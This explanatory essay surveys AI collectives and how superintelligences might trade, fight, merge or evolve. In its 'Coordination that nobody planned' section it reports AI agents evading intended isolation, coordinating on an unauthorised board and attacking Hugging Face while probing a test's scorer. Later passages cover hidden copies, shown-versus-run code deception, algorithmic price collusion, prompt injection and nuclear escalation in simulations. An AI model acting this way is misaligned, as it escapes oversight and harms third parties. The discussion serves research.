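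People directed the search at several points. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The successful group had received such guidance. The groups worked in parallel and shared findings, but people decided much of what to share.

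The developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion fragments produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI's researchers also estimated a cost in the millions.

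The theorem is probably correct, because GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a Lean version that passed the computer check. The written proof is less certain. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean version does not follow the argument in the 166-page paper. One inequality in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean statement requires five and is therefore weaker. Another bound differs in both content and proof.

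To show how this can happen, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a simple true statement and asked for a Lean translation. The model returned a correct proof, so the successful check did not show that the original was correct. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it will consider a solution for its prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

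The run shows that a large group of agents can solve a problem that people had failed to solve for about 90 years. It's unclear how much using a large group helped, because the agents used a new model that OpenAI describes as far more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has reported no comparison with one agent, or a hundred, working longer on the same problem.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect diminishing returns. It compares the OpenAI run to evolution and analyses a model in which an agent generates n variants of itself, keeps the best one and repeats. More variants always speed up improvement. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 log n, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 only doubles it, and on harder problems it approaches a ceiling. If the agent judges its variants by the wrong standard, having more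 of them leads it to the wrong behaviour sooner. The variants do not divide a problem into parts, however, so the model leaves out one of the main advantages of a real group.

The Navier–Stokes group was far from a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires very general ability. Few fields have anything like Lean, so a group working on economic policy or the design of a constitution could generate thousands of proposals without a quick way to tell which were right.

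### Coordination that nobody planned

OpenAI set up the Navier–Stokes agents to communicate, but agents can also organise themselves against their developers' intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

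The agents thus formed a swarm with a shared project and no appointed leader. This is evidence that a large collective does not always need a human designer or a central coordinator. But it happened once, among closely related agents that had similar tasks and little difficulty understanding each other. Rival systems with different training might find it much harder to cooperate spontaneously.

### People and machines together

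Human–machine groups have a longer record, which until recently was rather discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. This shortfall was largest on decisions, such as identifying fake reviews, and the teams did better when creating something. Teams tended to outperform both members working alone when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, probably in part because people overruled correct advice and accepted incorrect advice.

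Those experiments used systems that are now old. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company, to develop product ideas. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better and pairs with AI 0.39 better. The AI roughly replaced a colleague, and adding a second person helped little when the first already had AI. The experiment had no AI-only group, so it could not show whether people improved on what the AI would have done alone.

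A small partnership has since produced a result at least as striking as the one from OpenAI's 10,000 agents. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof-checking programs. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed without any outside force.

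Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem he already understood. Claude then, in his words, "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps he does not yet fully understand. Shortly after the announcements, nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming that the statements at the top of the Lean files matched the actual problems, and part of the evidence for the new Navier–Stokes proof was still unpublished.

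One person with an AI may therefore rival a group of thousands of agents, though thousands of copies of Claude can also run at once. In both cases, people mainly chose directions and passed ideas along, while the AI did most of the detailed reasoning. The human contribution might not last. In 2005, chess teams of people and computers, called centaurs, could beat both grandmasters and machines, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

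### Does a capable group have goals of its own?

A group can hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose three agents are deciding about a probe and agree to launch it only if the route is safe and there is enough fuel.

| | Is the route safe? | Is there enough fuel? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

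Suppose three agents agree to launch a probe if the route is safe and there is enough fuel, and otherwise not to launch. Two of them think the route is safe and two think there is enough fuel, but two oppose the launch because each doubts one of these things. To be consistent, the group has to overrule a majority on at least one question. If it votes on the route and the fuel and follows the result, it launches a probe that two of its three members oppose launching. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting procedure meeting a few reasonable conditions can always avoid this problem. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that an organisation that keeps its judgements consistent over time can have beliefs and aims of its own.

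Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to AI and suggest that a collective might have motives that none of its members has. An organisation would be the most likely case, because it can keep an aim while its members come and go, as a company does after its founder leaves. A market is less likely because, although it can move resources very efficiently towards some outcome, nothing in it corrects the course if the outcome changes.

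The July attack is harder to classify. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, yet hundreds of them worked towards it. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Each agent was taking the test and so had its own reason to do this, which meant the swarm could act together without a separate goal. Similar models in the same situation can arrive at the same plan for the same reason that they make the same mistakes.

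A developer who checked each member for dangerous aims could therefore miss the danger in two ways. In an organisation, the decision procedure could produce an aim that no member has. In a swarm of copies, a tendency that seems harmless in one agent could become a serious threat when hundreds act on it together. Tomašev and colleagues propose market rules and oversight for such groups, and suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Looking for such clusters might not have been enough in July, when the agents averaged only about 58 messages and files each.

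## Would superintelligences trade, fight or merge?

Several superintelligences in one solar system would need some of the same energy and matter. They could divide these by trade, fight over them, or merge into a single system that serves the aims of all its founders. States fight wars even though war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Very intelligent rivals would seem to have the same reason to avoid war, but the explanations political scientists have found for why states fight don't depend on what the rivals are made of.

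### The bargain that war throws away

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two rational states would not agree in advance on something close to the expected result of a war and avoid the losses from fighting. Suppose A and B both claim 100 units of energy. In a war the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 units to B. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both.

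More generally, let the whole stake be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the losses that war would cause A and B, whoever wins. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range has width a + b, so it exists whenever war causes any loss. The result assumes that the sides can divide the stake finely and that neither likes gambling for its own sake.

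A full explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a bargain that both would have preferred. It is not enough to say that each side hoped to gain from fighting, or that no world government existed to stop them. Fearon found two convincing reasons for missing such a bargain, broken promises and secrets, and a third he considered weaker.

### A rival that is about to grow stronger

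Suppose A and B must divide four stakes of 100 units, one after another. A war at any point settles all the stakes that remain, and B loses 10 units by fighting, whether or not it wins. A's chance of winning a war rises from 60 to 90 percent after the first stake. If B fights at once, it has a 40 percent chance of getting 400 units, so fighting is worth 160 − 10 = 150 units to B. If B chooses peace, A can give it at most the whole first stake, or 100 units. A war after that would be worth only 10 percent of 300 units minus 10, or 20 units, to B, so if A makes the later offers, it has no reason to give B more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 units to B, so B fights at once.

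War gives A an expected 230 units and B 150, while a peaceful deal could leave both better off, with 240 and 160. B would accept peace if it could rely on getting more than 50 of the last 300 units. A would promise that, but after growing stronger it would have no reason to keep its word unless it could bind itself or an outside power could enforce the deal. Fearon points out that B fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack.

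In this example, B fights only if A's chance of winning will rise above 0.8. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several seemingly different kinds of war. Superintelligences could produce such shifts much faster than states do. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to its capability, A would have to become six times as strong relative to B to raise its chance from 0.6 to 0.9. If A doubled its capability every week while B's stayed the same, that would take 18 days.

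The rising side could prevent the war by giving away some of its new strength. European powers used to do this and called it "compensation", and a superintelligence could hand over chips or power stations. But the recipient can use such a gift to demand more in the next negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because its leaders expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Computing hardware would have the same drawback as strategic territory.

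A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem even if neither side is growing. Suppose the stake is again a single 100 units, and fighting still uses up 10 units of each side's resources. A wins 72 percent of the time if it attacks first and 48 percent if B does. A will attack unless it gets at least 62 units, and B will attack unless A gets at most 58. No split satisfies both, although both would prefer many splits to a war.

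### Secrets and indivisible prizes

Peace can also fail because the sides disagree about who would win. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and B thinks its own is 0.5, A will demand more than 70 of the 100 units and B more than 40, so no split can satisfy both. Fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so at least one must know something the other doesn't. They can't resolve this by telling each other what they know, because each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither has reason to believe the other.

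Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about both armies, but Russia would not have believed their boasts, and revealing their plan of attack would have ruined it. A superintelligence that had found a flaw in its rival's security would have the same problem, because the rival would fix the flaw as soon as it heard about it.

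Fearon's weaker reason for war is that some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Rivals can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. In the first example, a lottery that A wins 60 percent of the time is worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, 10 more for each than war. Powell finds that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. But the loser of the lottery might still fight, so the underlying problem is again whether the parties can bind themselves to the result.

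### What greater intelligence would change

Better reasoning would prevent some wars that start from misjudgement, but it would not by itself stop a rival from bluffing or breaking a promise. To deal with both problems, superintelligences would need ways to prove what they know and to commit themselves to keeping their promises. Digital minds might have some ways of doing this that states lack.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that two AIs could each make a copy of itself and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would report only what the originals need to reach a deal, such as the odds in a war, and keep any weaknesses secret. An AI could also disclose its strength on condition that the other side has already committed to a fair lottery and to never using what it learns. Under the theory in DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information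 Disclosure*, agents that can disclose information conditionally always have a stable and efficient arrangement available, though they may not find it.

Clifton gives several reasons why wars might continue anyway. Early AIs might learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to build transparent successors. If becoming transparent takes time, an AI that tries it could fall behind. And a very complex civilisation's willingness to fight might be impossible to summarise, so a rival could discover it only by running huge simulations.

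Some minds might not count war as a loss. A spiteful agent values harm to its rival, and greater intelligence would only make it better at causing that harm. Training could produce spite by accident. If a developer rewards agents for finishing ahead of one another, an agent gains by giving up 5 units to make its rival lose 10.

### Cooperation between programs that can read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so two ordinary rational players who meet once both defect and get 1 point each.

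*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets the players submit computer programs that can read each other before they act. Suppose both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The two texts match, so both programs cooperate. If a player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1 point instead of 3. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium.

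Tennenholtz proved that the same method works in many other games. Programs that check each other's text and punish whoever deviates can make an outcome stable if it gives every player at least as much as that player could secure while all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

Exact matching is fragile, though, because two societies would defect against each other if their programs differed by a single space. A program could instead simulate the other program, but if both do this, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. Sooner or later one of the nested simulations cooperates without simulating further, and the rest copy it. According to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based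 Program Equilibria*, programs of this type respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, even if their code differs.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead of simulation. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's.

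They cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □P mean "a proof of P exists". The argument has four steps:

1. If FairBot finds a proof of P, its own rule makes it cooperate, so □P → P.
2. Anyone can establish step 1 by reading the program, so the logical system can prove □P → P.
3. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove □P → P can also prove P.
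4. A proof of P therefore exists. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so □A → B and □B → A. This means that if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is then provable, so both programs cooperate.

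FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 points when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in that case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. A readable mind that cooperates with everyone might therefore do badly among superintelligences of this type, because they cooperate only with minds whose own cooperation is conditional.

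Small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies with enough time to search defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now supplies a proof of defection. If the search is limited to proofs of ten characters, the program cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, since no proof is that short. Barasz and colleagues hold that their results carry over to programs with limited search if the limits are large enough. Critch and colleagues think it remains unclear whether existing logic can establish this for all of those results.

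These proofs are about short programs. Nobody can prove that a neural network with billions of weights will keep a promise, and a proof about today's weights would reveal little about a network that keeps learning. A superintelligence might get around this by putting part of its wealth under the control of a small, separate program that its rival can fully check. That would work for an exchange of goods, but it could not guarantee how the superintelligence itself would behave.

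The rival also needs to know that the code it reads is the code that runs. An AI could show a harmless program but run a different one, or it could run the program it showed on one machine while a hidden copy of itself prepares an attack from another. Carrying out the deal on hardware that both sides built and monitor would help with the first trick but not the second. Showing real code is also risky, because the rival might steal it or find weaknesses in it.

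### When one party is a living brain

A digital mind could back up a promise to another digital mind by showing its source code. No biological mind could match this, because a living brain has no source code. Even an excellent scan would produce a separate digital model, and a proof about the model would hold for the brain only if the scan had captured everything that matters. The brain would also keep changing after the scan. An analog machine that has adapted to its own hardware has the same problem.

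Cooperation doesn't always need proof, however. Critch and colleagues mention earlier work on "translucent" players, who sometimes reveal what they intend to do. Suppose one player's plan to defect is revealed with probability q, and the other player defects if it is revealed and cooperates otherwise. Defecting then earns the first player 5 points with probability 1 − q and 1 point with probability q, an average of 5 − 4q. Cooperating earns 3, which is better if q is above one half. With these payoffs, a lie detector that caught more than half of all plans to defect, without false alarms, would be enough.

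Cooperation can also work when only one side is readable. Suppose the person acts first and a digital partner runs a program that copies whatever the person does. The person gets 3 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they cooperate without having to prove anything. They need a trustworthy way to check the partner's program, which probably means relying on other machines. This method suits deliveries and payments, which the partner can see before it responds. It can't secure a promise never to attack, because there is never a point when the person has finished keeping it.

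A brain has one advantage because nobody can copy it. A person can offer their own life as a guarantee, much as rulers once exchanged hostages. A digital mind with a secret backup would lose very little if its partner destroyed the copy it had handed over.

### Merging into a common successor

In a message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) used companies as an analogy for two AIs that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each keeps secrets from the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but makes it harder to get staff to serve the company's interests. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third designed to pursue the aims of both.

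The usual design uses utility functions, which give each possible outcome a number according to how much a party wants it. The successor maximises

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where U_A and U_B are the parties' utilities and w is the weight that A has negotiated. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that there is little choice about this form. Suppose that both parties and the successor judge gambles by their average utility and agree on the probabilities, and that the successor always favours whatever both parties favour. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs.

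The share each party receives depends on the utility functions as well as the weights. If A's utility is simply the amount of energy it gets, and so is B's, then a successor with w = 0.6 gives all 100 units to A, because each unit adds more to the weighted total when A gets it. If each party instead gains the same utility from every doubling of its share, the successor gives A 60 units and B 40. The parties would therefore have to examine each other's utility functions very carefully before signing, and they might even change their own beforehand. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI whose goals are partly visible to others could have reason to alter them to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively.

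Merging could have prevented the war over the four stakes. If A and B had handed everything to a successor that gave A 60 units of each stake and B 40, they would have ended with 240 and 160 units in total, and A's later growth would have made no difference.

Disagreement about facts is harder to deal with. Suppose A would gain 10 units of utility from a new reactor if it works and lose 20 if it fails, while B would lose 20 if it works and gain 10 if it fails. A is 90 percent sure that the reactor will work, and B is 90 percent sure that it will fail. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both want to build it. But their utilities add up to −10 whether or not the reactor works, so a successor that weights them equally will refuse to build it, whatever probability it assigns to success. The successor can't both maximise a fixed weighted sum and respect what its founders agree on.

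In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Critch showed that an efficient successor to two parties, A and B, would have to shift weight towards the one whose beliefs predict events better. Suppose the weights start equal, and an event occurs that A had given a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. A's weight becomes 0.9 and B's 0.1. After a second such event, A's weight is almost 0.99. Both parties might agree to this, since each expects to be right, but one of them would soon have almost no influence. Minds that learned from very different experience, such as a brain and a language model, would be especially likely to face this risk.

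Two AIs could merge gradually by agreeing on a successor's design, building it where both can watch, transferring their resources to it in small steps and then shutting themselves down. The small steps limit what either AI can gain by cheating at any point. A hidden copy of one of them could still survive, but it would be dangerous only if it had hidden hardware or could take over the successor's.

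*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by combining utility functions. Nothing like this exists yet. Neither today's language models nor people have a written utility function to combine. A biological mind could join only through somebody's estimate of what it wants. People could also be left out. An AI that lets humans shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, unless one of them changes its position on shutdown.

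### Commitment races and threats

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause wars. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both do it at the same moment, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that AIs would have a similar reason to bind themselves early, before thinking carefully about the consequences.

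Two AIs can end up fighting even if neither is greedy, because they may have different standards of fairness. Suppose they will divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is proportional to its share, and B's to the square root of its share. One standard, the Nash solution, maximises the product of their utilities and gives A 66.7 units. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each AI the same fraction of the most utility it could get, and gives A 61.8 units. If A has bound itself to punish anyone who offers it less than 66.7, and B has bound itself to punish anyone who demands more than 61.8, they will fight over a difference of about 5 units.

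To the objection that intelligent agents would foresee a clash between their commitments, Kokotajlo replies that each might foresee it and still hurry to commit, since waiting lets the other side set the terms. To the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, he replies that a person can't become implacable at will, whereas an AI might only have to edit its code. His essay presents these claims as strong but weakly held, and they seem to depend on the AIs being unable to agree to wait. If the AIs met early enough to adopt a rule that every commitment becomes binding only after a delay, both sides would have time to notice the clash.

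Greater credibility also makes threats more effective. Clifton warns that a modest improvement in agents' ability to commit could increase the losses from conflict, because more agents would risk making threats and some would have to carry them out. Proofs and readable code therefore don't reliably make peace more likely.

Researchers have proposed ways to limit the damage from conflict between AIs. An AI with a "surrogate goal" would react to a threat against something unimportant, such as a simulation of clouds, as it would to a threat against what it values. An extortionist could then threaten the clouds instead, and carrying out the threat would do little harm. Two AIs could also agree to replace any war between them with a simulated one that uses few resources, and accept its result. Schemes that leave every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained, are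 called safe Pareto improvements. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes conditions under which agents would each choose such a scheme and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. The agenda treats the assumptions behind this result as an open problem.

### Would training make them bad at cooperation?

Game theory usually takes the players as given. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the way developers train AI would produce players poorly suited to cooperation. Models learn from fixed collections of text, then from fixed reward models, and developers evaluate them on fixed tests, none of which change in response to what the model does. A strategy that worked on past data can therefore fail in use, because people, institutions and other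 AIs adapt to it.

Trivedi and colleagues open with an example set in 2027. Competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system does its job well. They add that a more capable optimiser would exploit a pattern harder and so give others a stronger reason to change it.

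Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence would struggle to predict how others will react, because its arrival would create situations with no precedent, others would change their behaviour once they knew it was predicting them, and there are too many combinations of reactions to calculate. They also reject the idea that competition alone will produce cooperation, since cooperation normally requires repeated dealings with partners who can recognise one another, and software can easily change its identity.

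The argument is convincing for a system that stops learning when its developer releases it. It is weaker for one that keeps learning among its rivals, as a superintelligence probably would, and also if developers train AIs together from the start. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements over bad ones, so their conclusion is mainly that such systems would fall into wasteful patterns like the empty restaurants. This doesn't imply that they would go to war, or that two of them couldn't keep a contract.

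### How present AI agents behave

Experiments show that language models can cooperate but sometimes fail to. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had models play simple two-player games for ten rounds. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but after a single defection by its partner it never cooperated again. It did poorly in a game where the players prefer different meeting places but care more about meeting, because it failed to alternate between the two places. Asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own improved its coordination.

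Larger groups have trouble sharing a resource. Piatti and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put five agents in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double each month, up to that limit, so the agents can safely take 50 tons a month together. Across this and two similar tasks, even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing for a full year in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

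Agents can also cooperate at the expense of others. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Nobody told the agents to collude and they could not message each other, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above that level the prices were.

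*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on bargaining, an international competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The AIs then held well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents generally did better, while dominant ones claimed a larger share of the gains. Some entrants used prompt injection, which slips commands into a message to control the AI that reads it. Superintelligences that let each other read their thoughts would need protection against much stronger versions of this attack.

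The results are more worrying in simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent. The models had no real country to lose, and they may have treated the crises as the kind of fiction in which escalation is normal.

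Most of these models are now well behind the best ones, and none could inspect its opponent's code, make binding commitments or merge. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about how superintelligences might use such methods to avoid war. We can learn more about the period before those methods exist, when AIs can already act for companies and governments but can offer each other little more than promises. The models' sensitivity to wording matters most for that period, because it suggests that cooperation between two such agents may depend on instructions written without cooperation in mind.

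## What would natural selection do among them?

Even if superintelligences kept every agreement they made, selection would favour the kinds that multiplied fastest. Researchers disagree about how closely AI development already resembles natural selection. It is also unclear how much selection could still shape minds that redesign themselves.

### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA or living cells. Members of a population must differ (variation), they must resemble the members they come from (heredity), and some variants must leave more successors than others (differential fitness).

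Small differences in fitness add up quickly. Suppose a variant makes up 1 percent of a population and multiplies 5 percent more per generation than the rest. The ratio of the variant to everyone else starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so the variant reaches half of the population after t generations, where

1.05ᵗ = 99, or t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

This takes three months at one generation a day, but over 2,300 years at 25 years per generation, as for humans. A variant that starts at one in a million needs only about three times as many generations.

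An equation published by George Price in 1970 separates selection from everything else that changes a population. Let z be some trait of a mind, w the number of successors it leaves, and Δz the difference between its successors' trait and its own. The population's average trait then changes in one generation by

[Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of successors. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is selection. It is large when minds differ a lot in the trait and those with more of it leave more successors. The average E(w Δz) covers whatever happens between one generation and the next, such as mutation, learning or deliberate redesign.

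In the example, selection raises the variant's share by only 0.05 percentage points in the first generation, and by 1.2 points per generation once half the population has it. A designer who gave the trait to every new mind would make it universal in one generation. Selection can therefore act on a population without being the main cause of change in it.

### Which AI systems meet the conditions?

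Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that present AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, since models differ, developers can copy them, and people reuse the ones that perform best. That is true, but the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to web browsers too, noting that Internet Explorer died out and that its replacement uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. He also points out that heredity doesn't require reproduction, because new systems can imitate old ones. It is more useful to compare what decides which variants spread.

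| System | What varies | What later versions inherit | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial language models | Design, training data and weights | Methods, code and sometimes weights | Developers, then customers |
| Open-weight models | Changes that users make | The original weights | Many users with different aims |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's own code | The parent's code, with edits | Coding tests chosen by people |
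| Tierra | Random copying errors | The program's instructions | Which programs copy themselves most |
| Most computer viruses | Almost nothing | The whole program | Which computers are vulnerable |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a 2025 research system in which a language model rewrites the code of a programming agent, tests the result and lets the better agents produce more offspring. Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is a small digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray started it with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions, which nobody had designed, soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs, also undesigned, then evolved to exploit the parasites.

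Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking an AI system for five properties: it can start new instances of itself, changes to its prompts, memories or code persist in later instances, it has ways to produce such changes, something rewards some variants over others, and it can reach outside resources, such as rented computers. Many AI agents in 2026 have two or three of these properties. A system with all five could become a lineage without further help from its developers.

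### How it would differ from biology

Copies of a digital mind start with what it has learned, so digital lineages would pass on traits acquired during life. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals did the same.

Mutations are random, and most that have any effect are harmful. An engineer, human or artificial, can predict which changes are likely to help. Engineers can also make large changes at once, while every intermediate stage of a biological design must work well enough for the organism to survive.

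Unrelated digital lineages can also exchange code, as bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance. Open Forum describes how a language model might work out which ability it needs to survive, then find suitable code and add it to itself. Selection would then act partly on the code itself, which could spread even if it harmed the minds that adopted it, just as some pieces of bacterial DNA spread between cells even though they slow their host's growth.

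Living minds would have few of these advantages, and their genes would change only from one generation to the next. A hybrid's machine part could improve every day, while its brain would stay much the same for centuries.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, draw a different conclusion from the same facts. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is most clearly Darwinian when many small, undirected variations pass from parent to offspring in separate lineages. As designers borrow from many sources and make large, planned changes, the lineages mix and selection explains less of the result. Boudry and Friederich say this holds whether the designers are people or self-improving AIs.

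### Would selection make them selfish?

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He imagines companies giving AI agents more and more freedom because their competitors do. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, less scrupulous systems would outcompete them.

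Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is a program that takes over someone's job. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach and less alarming, because even a very obedient AI could be selfish if its obedience made it popular and put people out of work.

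Biologists know several ways in which selection can favour altruism. Animals may help relatives, who share their genes, or partners who return the favour. Hendrycks thinks these would do little for humans, who are not related to AIs and would eventually have little to offer them. Among superintelligences, however, they could work very well. By a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when

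r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r measures how closely the two are related. For human siblings r is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For exact copies r is 1, and any sacrifice pays if it gives another copy slightly more than it costs. Selection might therefore produce lineages whose members readily die for one another but have no regard for outsiders. Dealings between lineages would have to depend on trade and enforceable promises.

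Boudry and Friederich object that a competitive market isn't the same as blind selection. Cattle and dogs competed fiercely for survival as farmers bred them, but the docile ones won because people chose which animals could breed. AI companies likewise have customers who want obedient and helpful products. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

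### Breeders and ecosystems

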